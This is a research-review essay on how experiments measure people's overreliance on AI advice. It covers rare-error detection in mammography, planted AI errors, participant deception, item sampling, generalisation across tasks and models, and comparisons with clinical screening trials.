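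The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20% in ordinary work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Both differences are in the direction expected if radiologists need stronger evidence to report a cancer when cancer is rare. But the rates imply that d′, a measure of how well the radiologists told cancers from healthy cases, was about 1.4 in ordinary work and 1.8 in the laboratory, so they may also have been worse at telling them apart in ordinary work. The difference in d′ is uncertain because there were only 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases.

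The two sets of readings also differed in setting, since one was done during real clinical work and the other was plainly an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. They could not separate the effects of setting and cancer rate, because a high cancer rate in the clinic would alert staff, and a laboratory study with a realistic rate would require thousands of healthy mammograms.

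When targets appear in 1% of cases, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5 and equal payoffs would miss about 99% of them. The radiologists did far better, as one would expect of people who consider a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary follow-up. However, higher stakes may not fully offset rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people detect them, but frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

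Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects. Participants who could not change their answers missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed 4% and 10%, and rarity had no significant effect. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered "no" too quickly. They doubted that the same thing happened in radiology, where readers take 30 to 90 seconds per scan and a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues had found no effect of rarity on accuracy.

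The later hospital results count against that doubt. Gur's finding is compatible with them, as Evans and colleagues point out, because Gur measured how well readers separated diseased from healthy cases across all thresholds. A reader can keep that ability and still miss more cancers by requiring stronger evidence before calling a case diseased. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If they are right, a study with frequent errors may make people look more alert than they are at work, and raising the stakes may not be enough to correct this.

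The effect also appears among people who label cases for AI systems. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed more than half of the targets when 10% of cases contained one. Combining more labellers' judgements did not help in that condition because most of them made the same mistake. A company that has several employees approve the same AI output could face a similar problem if they all expect it to be correct.

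An AI that is wrong on 5% of outputs may fail in dozens of ways, so each type of error can be much rarer than errors overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If researchers plant the same type of mistake ten times, participants can learn to look for it, which real users could not do.

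Planting targets can change how people respond. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding fake targets led people to find more targets, but in the second experiment false alarms nearly tripled and sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well people tell the cases apart, did not improve. Participants had instead lowered their threshold for reporting a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar result from an earlier series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. Of the seven changes they tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback led people to find more rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. An overreliance study that plants many errors and tells participants the right answers may have the same effect.

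### The first failure of a reliable system

A long run of correct output makes the next error especially easy to miss. In the chat experiment by Jones and colleagues, 95% of the students whose advisor had always been right until then adopted its last answer, which was wrong about half the time. Even if all the students who refused had received wrong advice, roughly 90% of those who met their first error would still have accepted it.

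That estimate depends on the feedback that showed students the advisor's perfect record. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, a good record made no difference. Everyday users rarely get such feedback, so for them the first real error may be no more dangerous than later ones they also fail to notice.

People who notice an early error may overreact. Erlei and colleagues cite several studies in which people responded more strongly to early errors, and others in which people abandoned a superior algorithm after seeing it fail. People can therefore rely on the same system too much before its first visible failure and too little afterwards, and averaging reliance over the whole session would hide both problems.

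Each participant encounters a first error only once, so studying how people respond to it takes many participants. Researchers can vary when it occurs, for example by placing it in the second output for some participants and the twentieth for others, and then analyse acceptance of that error separately from acceptance of later ones.

### Six film questions and "I don't know"

One widely reported experiment shows how much a result can depend on the choice of errors. In the news report *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Constantin (2026) stated that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The figures come from a paper by Marcoccia and colleagues, who ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon,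 and could decline to answer any of them.

The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so they chose questions about details too minor to appear often in online text, which makes a language model likely to invent an answer. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which got such questions wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants could query it live, but about 10% of requests failed. The later experiments used 18 stored answers from the model, three for each question. In three experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

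| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, stored answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no payment for accuracy | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, gains and losses | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, gains and losses | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
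| 4, advice always shown, no payment for accuracy | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, advice always shown, gains and losses | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The two headline comparisons come from different groups of participants. The fall from 44% to 3% is from experiment 1b, which had 310 participants and showed the largest drop. The fall from 27% to 9% is from the combined groups in experiments 2 to 4 that were not paid for accuracy.

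The 9% mostly reflects the choice of questions. Under the researchers' marking scheme, one or two of the 18 stored answers could earn credit, such as the one that called the turtle green, so someone who copied every answer would score between 6% and 11% on average. If people copied just as readily from an AI that was right on 80% of the questions, access to it would roughly triple their accuracy.

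The fall in "I don't know" answers is more informative. Participants received AI access at random, and the drop appeared in every experiment, whether they had to request the advice or saw it automatically. This is good evidence that a ready answer makes people much more willing to answer questions like these, which they had little means of checking. The experiments do not show how often people would say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right, a case that Marcoccia and colleagues call untested. With such an AI, fewer "I don't know" answers could be an improvement.

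The researchers argue that this drop "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what the participants could know, and the published procedure does not mention telling them how often the AI was wrong. They had some reason to expect a chatbot to know about films. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others.

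The confidence ratings in experiment 2 support this interpretation. Participants who had the AI and could lose money rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average, although only 17% of their answers were correct. Under that payment rule, answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If the ratings reflect what participants believed, answering was usually the right choice given those beliefs, and their mistake was to believe the AI.

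### Whether participants believe in the AI

Participants may also doubt what the researchers tell them, especially when the AI is simulated. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, seven of which used a simulated AI. Collins suspects that many participants in the past decade's experiments did not believe that the answers came from an AI.

Experimental economists object to such deception on principle, and some of their journals reject papers that use it. They distinguish withholding information, which most experiments require, from telling participants something false. Collins explains that suspicious participants may behave differently, which undermines the experiment. Deception can also harm other researchers, because people who discover it may distrust the next study. This is a particular problem with online workers who take part in many studies.

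Suspicion could bias results in either direction. Participants who guess that the researchers planted errors may search for them, which real users would not do. Others may trust the answers more because they assume that researchers would not show them nonsense. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) offers some early evidence that the supposed source may matter little. The 118 students in that study gave a GPT model's advice about the same weight whether it was labelled as coming from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". But a study of this size could have missed a modest effect, and it did not test how people respond when they think the answers are fake.

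Researchers sometimes also misstate how accurate the AI is. Collins reports that Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told participants that a model was 85% accurate, when it was right on 70.8% of its training data and 66.5% of the test data. They chose the 15 practice cases to match the false figure. They wanted to induce anchoring bias, the tendency to stick too closely to an initial piece of information. They defended the gap between stated and actual accuracy as realistic because models often perform worse on new data than their developers expect.

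A false accuracy figure can make someone who reasons perfectly appear to overrely on an AI. Suppose an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5 and equal payoffs believes that 15% of the AI's outputs are wrong, when 33.5% are. They will catch 34% of the errors, compared with 62% if they knew the true rate. A study that gives participants a false figure can show what happens when a vendor exaggerates, but the extra errors participants accept are not evidence of bias. Participants could hardly have detected the exaggeration either, because an AI that gets 12 of 15 cases right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

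Letting people experience an error rate is also different from stating it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites earlier work in which people's expectations of target prevalence affected their searches differently depending on whether those expectations came from experience or from instructions. Participants who are told the true error rate may therefore not behave like someone who has used a system for months.

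There is still a good case for controlling what participants see. Without control, some participants in an overreliance study might see five easy errors and others one difficult error, and the researchers could not compare them fairly. The 2015 international PISA tests of collaborative problem solving used scripted computer partners so that every student taking a given task had the same kind of partner. Peh and colleagues cite a pilot study in which students' problem-solving scores did not differ significantly between scripted and human partners, although their collaboration scores were higher with scripted ones. Peh and colleagues nevertheless leave their AI unscripted in most tasks, because a script would remove the AI behaviour that people have to learn to handle.

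Researchers can keep much of this control without lying by showing participants stored output from a real model and telling them that it was selected and may contain more errors than usual. The warning will probably make participants more careful, but researchers can measure its effect by giving it to only half of them and telling the rest nothing about the selection.

Researchers can also ask participants afterwards whether they believed that the answers came from an AI. They should not simply exclude participants who did not believe this, because people who spot more errors are more likely to become suspicious. Excluding them would remove the most careful checkers and exaggerate overreliance.

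### What a report on injected errors should disclose

Readers need enough detail to judge how the errors compare with those of the system they care about. A report should include:

- the model and version, the instructions it received, and any changes the researchers made to its output;
- how the researchers chose the questions and errors, including how many outputs they examined and rejected;
- every error in full, with its type and how often people notice it when someone tells them to look for mistakes;
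- the share of outputs that were wrong, the position of the first error, and the error rate in the intended use;
- what participants heard about the AI's accuracy, and what they gained or lost from misses and false alarms;
- objections to correct outputs as well as to wrong ones;
- whether participants could challenge the AI, and how it responded;
- how many participants believed that the AI was real.

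If a study's error rate is much higher than the rate in real use, readers can't infer from the disclosed rate alone how many errors people would accept in real use. Researchers can estimate this better by giving separate groups different rates, such as 30%, 10% and 5%, while keeping the kinds of errors and the payoffs the same. If people catch a smaller share of the errors as the rate falls, the result at 30% probably overestimates how well they would catch errors from a system that errs 2% of the time.

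## Generalising to other people, test items, tasks and AI models

Even a study with realistic errors at a realistic rate tests a particular group of people on a particular set of questions with a particular AI model. Suppose 300 online workers check an AI's summaries of news articles and accept half of its errors. Applying that 50% to lawyers checking summaries of contracts assumes that the differences between the two situations do not affect the rate, or that an analysis can correct for them.

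Egami and Hartman's taxonomy, used in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026), helps spell out such assumptions. A study can differ from its intended use in population, treatment (what participants receive), outcome or context. The table applies these categories to overreliance.

| What differs | What researchers must assume | How the assumption can fail |
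|---|---|---|
| People | After adjustment for measured characteristics, whatever else led people to take part is unrelated to how the AI affects them | People who like AI sign up more often, and nobody measured this |
| AI model or interface | The version in the study has the same average effect as the version in use | The newer model's mistakes sound more convincing |
| Outcome | The effect on the measured outcome equals the effect on the one that matters | A warning helps during the session, but users ignore it a month later |
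| Task and setting | The setting changes the effect only through features the researchers measured | One firm holds reviewers responsible for missed errors, and nobody recorded this |

Test items have no category of their own, and generalising to other items requires the further assumption that the errors in the study resemble a random sample of the errors users will meet.

Researchers can more easily generalise across a characteristic that varies within their study. If a study includes both novices and experts, they can estimate how expertise changes the result and reweight their data to match a workforce with a different mix. If every participant is a novice, reweighting cannot help because the data contain no information about the effect of expertise.

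Predicting the size of an effect in a new setting takes stronger assumptions than predicting its direction.

### Novices, experts and online workers

Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 recruited novices, so we can only assume that most results on appropriate reliance apply to professionals. Earlier work, as summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), suggests that this assumption is risky because experts tend to discount even good advice, while novices tend to follow even bad advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

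*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Each participant judged 20 responses in each of five conditions, one without AI and four with it. The AI was wrong about four of the 20 responses.

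Chen and colleagues report average overreliance of 66% for the tutors and 74% for the online group, but these averages include the condition without AI, in which nobody could rely on it. Without that condition, the averages are 70% and 80%. When working alone, the tutors got 52% of the same kind of questions wrong and the online group got 54% wrong, so the AI's mistakes added about 18 percentage points for the tutors and 26 for the online group.

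The tutors' lower figure does not show that they were better at spotting errors. Without AI they were no more accurate than the online group (70% and 71%), so their training gave them no measurable advantage in checking the AI's answers. They also overrode more of its correct advice, and with AI they got 72% right, compared with 76% for the online group. The AI alone would have scored 80%. The tutors were much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39, so something other than training may explain the difference between the groups.

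Studies also define "expert" differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* uses the term for people who consider themselves knowledgeable, whether or not they have any qualification. Confidence can make people reject advice without helping them to recognise which advice is wrong. Results from self-described experts may therefore be weak evidence about radiologists, whose training gives them both confidence and the ability to recognise wrong advice.

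Online participants may now also use their own AI during a study. Someone who pastes the questions into a chatbot may catch a planted error without thinking about it, and in a two-step protocol the first answer, which is meant to be their own, may come from the chatbot. Estimates of how common this is vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 people and found AI-assisted answers from under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for online work.

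The best evidence on how often Prolific participants use AI comes from their chat histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT records of 408 weekly users to the 712,930 submissions they had made to studies on the site. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but in only 1% of their submissions, and 5% of the users accounted for 64% of the cases. At that rate, a study with 300 participants would contain about three assisted submissions.

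The rate of assistance could be higher in studies of overreliance. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more likely in studies that took longer and paid more, and about half of the assisted submissions involved help with knowledge or reasoning. They also could not see participants' use of other chatbots, which most participants had. But they studied only regular ChatGPT users, who probably consult it more than the average study participant.

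Fully automated participants seem to be a smaller problem so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed a video attention check. Such checks do not stop a person from consulting a chatbot about one hard question, and 40% of the assisted submissions in the chat histories contained just one exchange.

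Banning participants from using other AI tools makes a result easier to interpret but can make the study less realistic. An engineer reviewing code written by one model may well use another model to look for faults. Researchers should allow and record this if they want to know how many faults reach customers, but prevent it if they are studying how well people check code unaided.

### Why five errors cannot stand for all errors

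Many studies recruit hundreds of people and show each of them the same few AI errors, which is the double standard that Brunswik saw in psychology. Some errors are much easier to catch than others, so the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers happened to pick. If every participant sees the same errors, the uncertainty in that average is approximately:

variance of the estimate = variance between people ÷ number of people + variance between items ÷ number of items

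The first variance describes how much people differ in their tendency to accept errors, and the second describes how much errors differ in how often people accept them. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's result and the true average for all such people and errors. Suppose both variances are 0.04, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

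| People | AI errors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 0.090 |
| 600 | 5 | 0.090 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.064 |
| 300 | 150 | 0.020 |

Doubling the number of people barely changes the standard error, because with 300 people the first term is already tiny (0.00013, compared with 0.008 for the items). Even with a million people, the standard error would be 0.089. A full calculation would add a third term for chance in individual answers, but that term is also small because 300 people answering five items give 1,500 answers.

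If participants in the first study accept 50% of the errors, a rough 95% interval for the true rate runs from 32% to 68%. An analysis that ignores the variance between items would give an interval of about 48% to 52%, which is correct only as an estimate of how often people like these accept those five errors.

Comparing two groups on the same items helps because an error that fools everyone raises the overreliance rate in both groups. But an explanation or warning may work better on some errors than on others. If its effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across errors, testing only five errors contributes a standard error of about 4.5 points to the estimated average effect, however many people take part.

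*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of an effect that depends on the item. Its 200 Prolific participants identified people's professions from short biographies, as in the study of session length by Zhang, Tong and colleagues. About half saw highlighted words that explained the AI's predictions. The researchers selected 14 biographies that the model got wrong, and each participant judged five with the AI and nine without it. The researchers treated a biography as hard if people without AI disagreed about the answer.

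On easy biographies, explanations made people agree with the AI's errors less often. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with explanations seemed to agree with the errors more often than people without them. A study with mostly easy items could therefore conclude that explanations prevent overreliance, while a study with mostly hard items could conclude that they have no effect or make it worse.

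The evidence for this pattern is modest. The effect varied with difficulty to a statistically significant degree for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). The analysis allowed for differences between people but did not treat the biographies as a sample, so the significant result does not show that the pattern would recur with 14 different biographies. Difficulty is a property of the biographies, and many of the 14 had similar scores in the middle of the range, so there is little evidence about the easiest and hardest ones.

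The selection also excluded some of the model's most persuasive errors. Zhang and colleagues began with 30 mistakes and dropped 11 because the most common answer among 12 volunteers matched the AI's. This makes sense if the aim is to find cases where the AI changes people's minds, but results from the remaining errors probably understate how many of the model's mistakes people would accept in practice.

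In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the pattern was the opposite: explanations reduced overreliance only when the maze was hard. Both results can be right because the items were hard for different reasons. A hard maze takes longer, but anyone can check the answer by tracing the route. When a hard biography fits several professions equally well, more effort doesn't help people identify the right one. Researchers who want to generalise from easy to hard items therefore have to say what makes the hard items hard.

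### Different tasks and settings

The best evidence that results vary between tasks concerns performance, which depends only partly on overreliance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It compared people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone, and found that the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations on average.

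That average describes few individual studies well. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by an average of 0.54. Tasks that asked people to choose between options showed an average loss of 0.27, while tasks that asked them to create something showed an average gain of 0.19, although that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

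Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Anyone who had tested only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at deciding when to trust the AI on it.

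People also carry expectations from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people on Prolific a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures, after excluding another 35 for breaking the rules. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then learned the right answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be correct next time.

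The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task into the next. For every 10 points higher their estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher. Within each task, they moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, would require. They also delegated more decisions to the AI when they thought it was more accurate.

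Some of the link between tasks may reflect general optimism about AI, which would raise a person's estimates on every task. But Biswas and colleagues report that the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when they left participants' own beliefs out of the analysis. General optimism cannot explain that, because the first task was assigned at random. They call a complete reset the rational response, which seems too strict because the same system was used in all three tasks, and its record on one is some evidence about its ability on another.

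The results mean that reliance in a single-task experiment depends partly on what participants did with AI beforehand. An office worker whose AI assistant has just written a good email may check its spreadsheet less carefully than a participant using the assistant for the first time. The experiment cannot show how many more errors that worker would accept, because participants chose whether to hand a question to the AI before seeing its answer. Each task was also paired with only one level of AI accuracy, so comparisons between tasks cannot separate the effect of the task from that of accuracy. Rotating the accuracy levels among the tasks would have separated these effects and still let each participant experience all three levels, though some would have used an implausibly accurate grammar checker.

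Workplaces and countries raise a similar difficulty. Boyarsky and colleagues show mathematically that if an effect depends on several features of a site, experiments at S sites provide only S − 1 independent comparisons. More participants at each site make those comparisons more precise but do not add new ones. In their example, experiments on small loans in six countries provide at most five comparisons for nine features.

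Suppose a warning cuts accepted errors by 10 percentage points at a company that has neither automated tests nor tight deadlines, and by 22 points at one that has both. A third company has tests but no tight deadlines. The first two results show that tests and deadlines together add 12 points to the effect, but not how much of that comes from tests. Without further assumptions, the effect at the third company could be almost anything. If the researchers assume that neither feature changes the effect by more than 10 points in either direction, then tests must add between 2 and 10 points, and the warning should cut accepted errors at the third company by 12 to 20 points.

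This calculation assumes that the effects of the two features add together. Allowing tests to matter more under a deadline would introduce another unknown. Readers who find the 10-point limit too generous or too strict can change it and see how the answer changes.

### When the tested model is replaced

In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) calls the problem of applying findings at a later date "temporal validity", and argues that results become outdated faster when the thing under study changes quickly. Munger was writing about social science and the internet, but the argument applies especially to AI, because a company may have withdrawn the model by the time a journal publishes the experiment.

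A new model can change the measured rate of overreliance even if people behave as before. In the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, workers caught 82% of confused digits but only 31% of breaches of the accounting rules. At those rates, if a model made ten errors of each kind, workers would accept about 9 of the 20, or 44%. If its successor never confused digits but still broke the rules ten times, workers would accept about 7 of its 10 errors, or 69%. The overreliance rate would rise by more than half, even though workers would accept about two fewer errors.

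Users also change. In the survey by Sehgal and colleagues, about 63% of Prolific workers said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. A novice in a 2021 experiment had probably never talked to an AI like ChatGPT, so repeating that experiment today with the original model might give a different result.

Some earlier findings appear to generalise to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis with experiments on generative AI, almost none of which the earlier analysis had included. AI agents found the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations (0.64 in the earlier analysis). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI again did worse than either the people or the AI alone,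 whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.23 in the earlier analysis).

The broad pattern therefore held when the AI changed from mostly older kinds to generative models, but the more detailed findings were less stable. In the first analysis, neither explanations nor the type of participant made a detectable difference. In the second, people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Both analyses compare studies that also differ in other ways, so either could be misleading. Variation between results remained very high, above 92% by the same measure as before.

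Findings about why people check an AI's output are more likely to last than rates of accepted errors. People will probably still check less when checking takes more effort, whichever model they use. But a model that links each claim to its source makes checking easier and could lower the rate of accepted errors, while one that produces 50 files at once makes checking harder and could raise it.

Whether people should defer to an AI can also change from one model to another. The people classifying birds did well to rely partly on their own judgement because they were more accurate than the AI. If a new model were right 99% of the time, overruling it as often would probably make them less accurate.

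### Remedies and their costs

The easiest way to cover more errors is to give different participants different ones. With a pool of 150 errors, 300 people could judge five each, so that ten people see every error. Under the earlier assumptions, the standard error would be about 0.023 instead of 0.090, with no increase in participants' workload. A mixed model, a statistical model that treats both the people and the items as samples from larger groups, can then estimate how much each varies, which it cannot do well with only five items. The main extra work is finding 150 natural errors and having someone confirm that each is wrong, which in medicine or law means paying an expert.

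Mixed models would also improve later reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis measured accuracy on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500. Like most meta-analyses, theirs weighted results by the variation between participants and did not account for the number of images.

Researchers can generalise across tasks by varying them within one experiment. For example, they might combine three tasks, two error rates and two AI models to make 12 versions of the study. With 100 people in each version they would need 1,200 participants, but they could see whether a warning works in all 12 or only where errors are frequent. If the warning's effect has the same direction in every version, that is much better evidence for its direction in a thirteenth situation than one large study of a single version would provide. Separate teams could do something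 similar if they used common tasks, payment rules and measures, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommended in 2024, and shared their raw data. However, teams would then have less freedom to fit a task to their own question, and a weakness in a common task would affect everyone's results.

Running the same study at several workplaces addresses differences in setting, but it takes more work because each site has to grant access, train staff and supply its own cases. Mathematical work by Boyarsky and colleagues suggests spending a fixed budget on more sites with fewer people at each, provided each site still has enough people for a usable estimate. The choice of sites also matters, because three hospitals with the same software, deadlines and rules on responsibility provide little information about a fourth that differs in all of these.

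Testing two generations of a model side by side gives an early indication of how soon a result will stop applying to newer models. If people accept similar shares of the older and newer model's errors, the finding may also hold for the next model, although two models are a very small sample. Researchers can also keep the outputs they used, so that others can later show the same errors to new participants and find out whether a different result reflects a change in people or in the model.

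Where none of this is feasible, researchers can at least state the scope of their claim. For Zhang and colleagues, an accurate statement might be that explanations reduced agreement with 14 selected errors when the profession was easy to identify, among native English speakers with degrees who took part through Prolific in June 2023. A hospital reading this, rather than "explanations reduce overreliance", could see how many assumptions it would have to add before using the result.

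## Comparing laboratory results with observed use

The most direct way to learn whether a laboratory result holds in real use is to measure the same behaviour in both places. Suppose people in an experiment accept 50% of an AI's errors, or 30% if they see a warning first. At work, they accept 20% without the warning and 12% with it. The experiment greatly overstated how many errors people accept at work, but it ranked the two conditions correctly, and the warning reduced accepted errors by 40% in both places. A company could have used the experiment to choose between the two interfaces, but a regulator could not have used it to decide whether staff catch enough of the AI's errors.

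The two settings can also produce the same ranking for different reasons. The warning might work in the experiment because participants suspect the researchers of planting errors, and in the workplace because it delays the "approve" button by a few seconds. If the company later removed the delay, the benefit would disappear, and researchers could not have predicted this from the experiment. To find out whether the causes match, researchers have to vary the suspected cause in both settings.

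Breast screening is a good place to see how such comparisons work, because hospitals keep both the images and the radiologists' original decisions.

### Radiologists in the clinic and in test sessions

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The researchers then compared the radiologists' laboratory recommendations with their original clinical decisions about whether to call women back for more tests. The radiologists performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic than in the laboratory.

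*Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013) made a similar comparison, but its results suggested the opposite. Ten expert readers in Australia each reread 200 of their own past cases. Five read their cases once in their usual clinic and once in a laboratory, at least four months apart. The other five read theirs in the laboratory without the women's earlier mammograms, which they would normally have had. Scores were generally higher in the tests than in the original clinical work, although the increase was statistically significant for only three of the ten readers.

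The two studies differed in what the radiologists could see. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the 2008 study had computer-aided diagnosis (software that marks suspicious areas) only in the clinic. The Australian readers had the same information in both settings, except when the researchers removed the earlier images.

However, Soh and colleagues' choice of cases could by itself have raised the test scores. A complete set contained ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, so each reader's clinical detection rate for the set was 50% by design. Someone who normally catches more than half of such cancers will tend to score above 50% on a second reading, even if the setting has no effect. Studies of AI errors can have the same problem. If researchers pick errors that users accepted at work and show them to the same users again,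 the users will probably accept fewer of them, and the laboratory will seem to make people more careful.

The Australian study also measured how consistent readers are with themselves, which any comparison of this kind needs. Five other readers read one set of cases twice under identical conditions, and their two readings agreed at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between clinic and test was 0.72 to 0.73 when earlier images were available and 0.69 when they were not. With only two readings, 0.5 on this scale means no correlation, so these figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.54, 0.45 and 0.38. The tests therefore predicted clinical decisions only moderately well, but most of the disagreement would probably have occurred even if both readings had taken place under the same conditions.

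Where readers took the test seems to have mattered little. Their confidence ratings departed from their clinical ones by similar amounts in their own clinic and in the laboratory. *Radiologist Self-training* reports no significant overall difference in performance between workshops and workplaces, based on 562 test readings by 335 Australian radiologists. But people in both places knew they were taking a test, and no patient depended on the result. When Evans and colleagues hid test cases in ordinary clinical work, radiologists missed more cancers than they did in the laboratory.

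### Wrong AI ratings and screening trials

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured whether radiologists accept an AI's errors, which none of these comparisons did. In the experiment, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

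| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Two neighbouring BI-RADS ratings can lead to the same decision, such as a return to routine screening, so these figures do not mean that an AI's mistake would lead most radiologists to mistreat a patient. As the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, the experiment also had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, so it cannot show how many of the ratings would have been wrong anyway. Another experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, measured missed cancers directly. Radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a case was clear, and they spent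 less time looking at the cancers.

Results from real screening programmes look much better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The AI scored each woman's risk, and low-risk examinations went to one radiologist instead of the usual two. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and needed 44% fewer readings. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists chose when to use AI. Eisemann and colleagues reported the same year that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it.

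These results do not contradict the experiments, because they answer a different question. Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists do when the AI is wrong. The screening studies measured how many cancers a whole programme finds, and the AI is right about most of them. An imaginary group of 100 women with cancer shows how both results can be true:

| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
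|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the cancer | 85 | 66 | 80 |
| AI misses the cancer | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 86 |

The AI raises the number of cancers found from 75 to 86, but radiologists accept nine of its 15 misses, including three they would have caught on their own. A trial that reported only the totals would not show these accepted misses, and an experiment that reported only the second row would not show that the women were better off overall.

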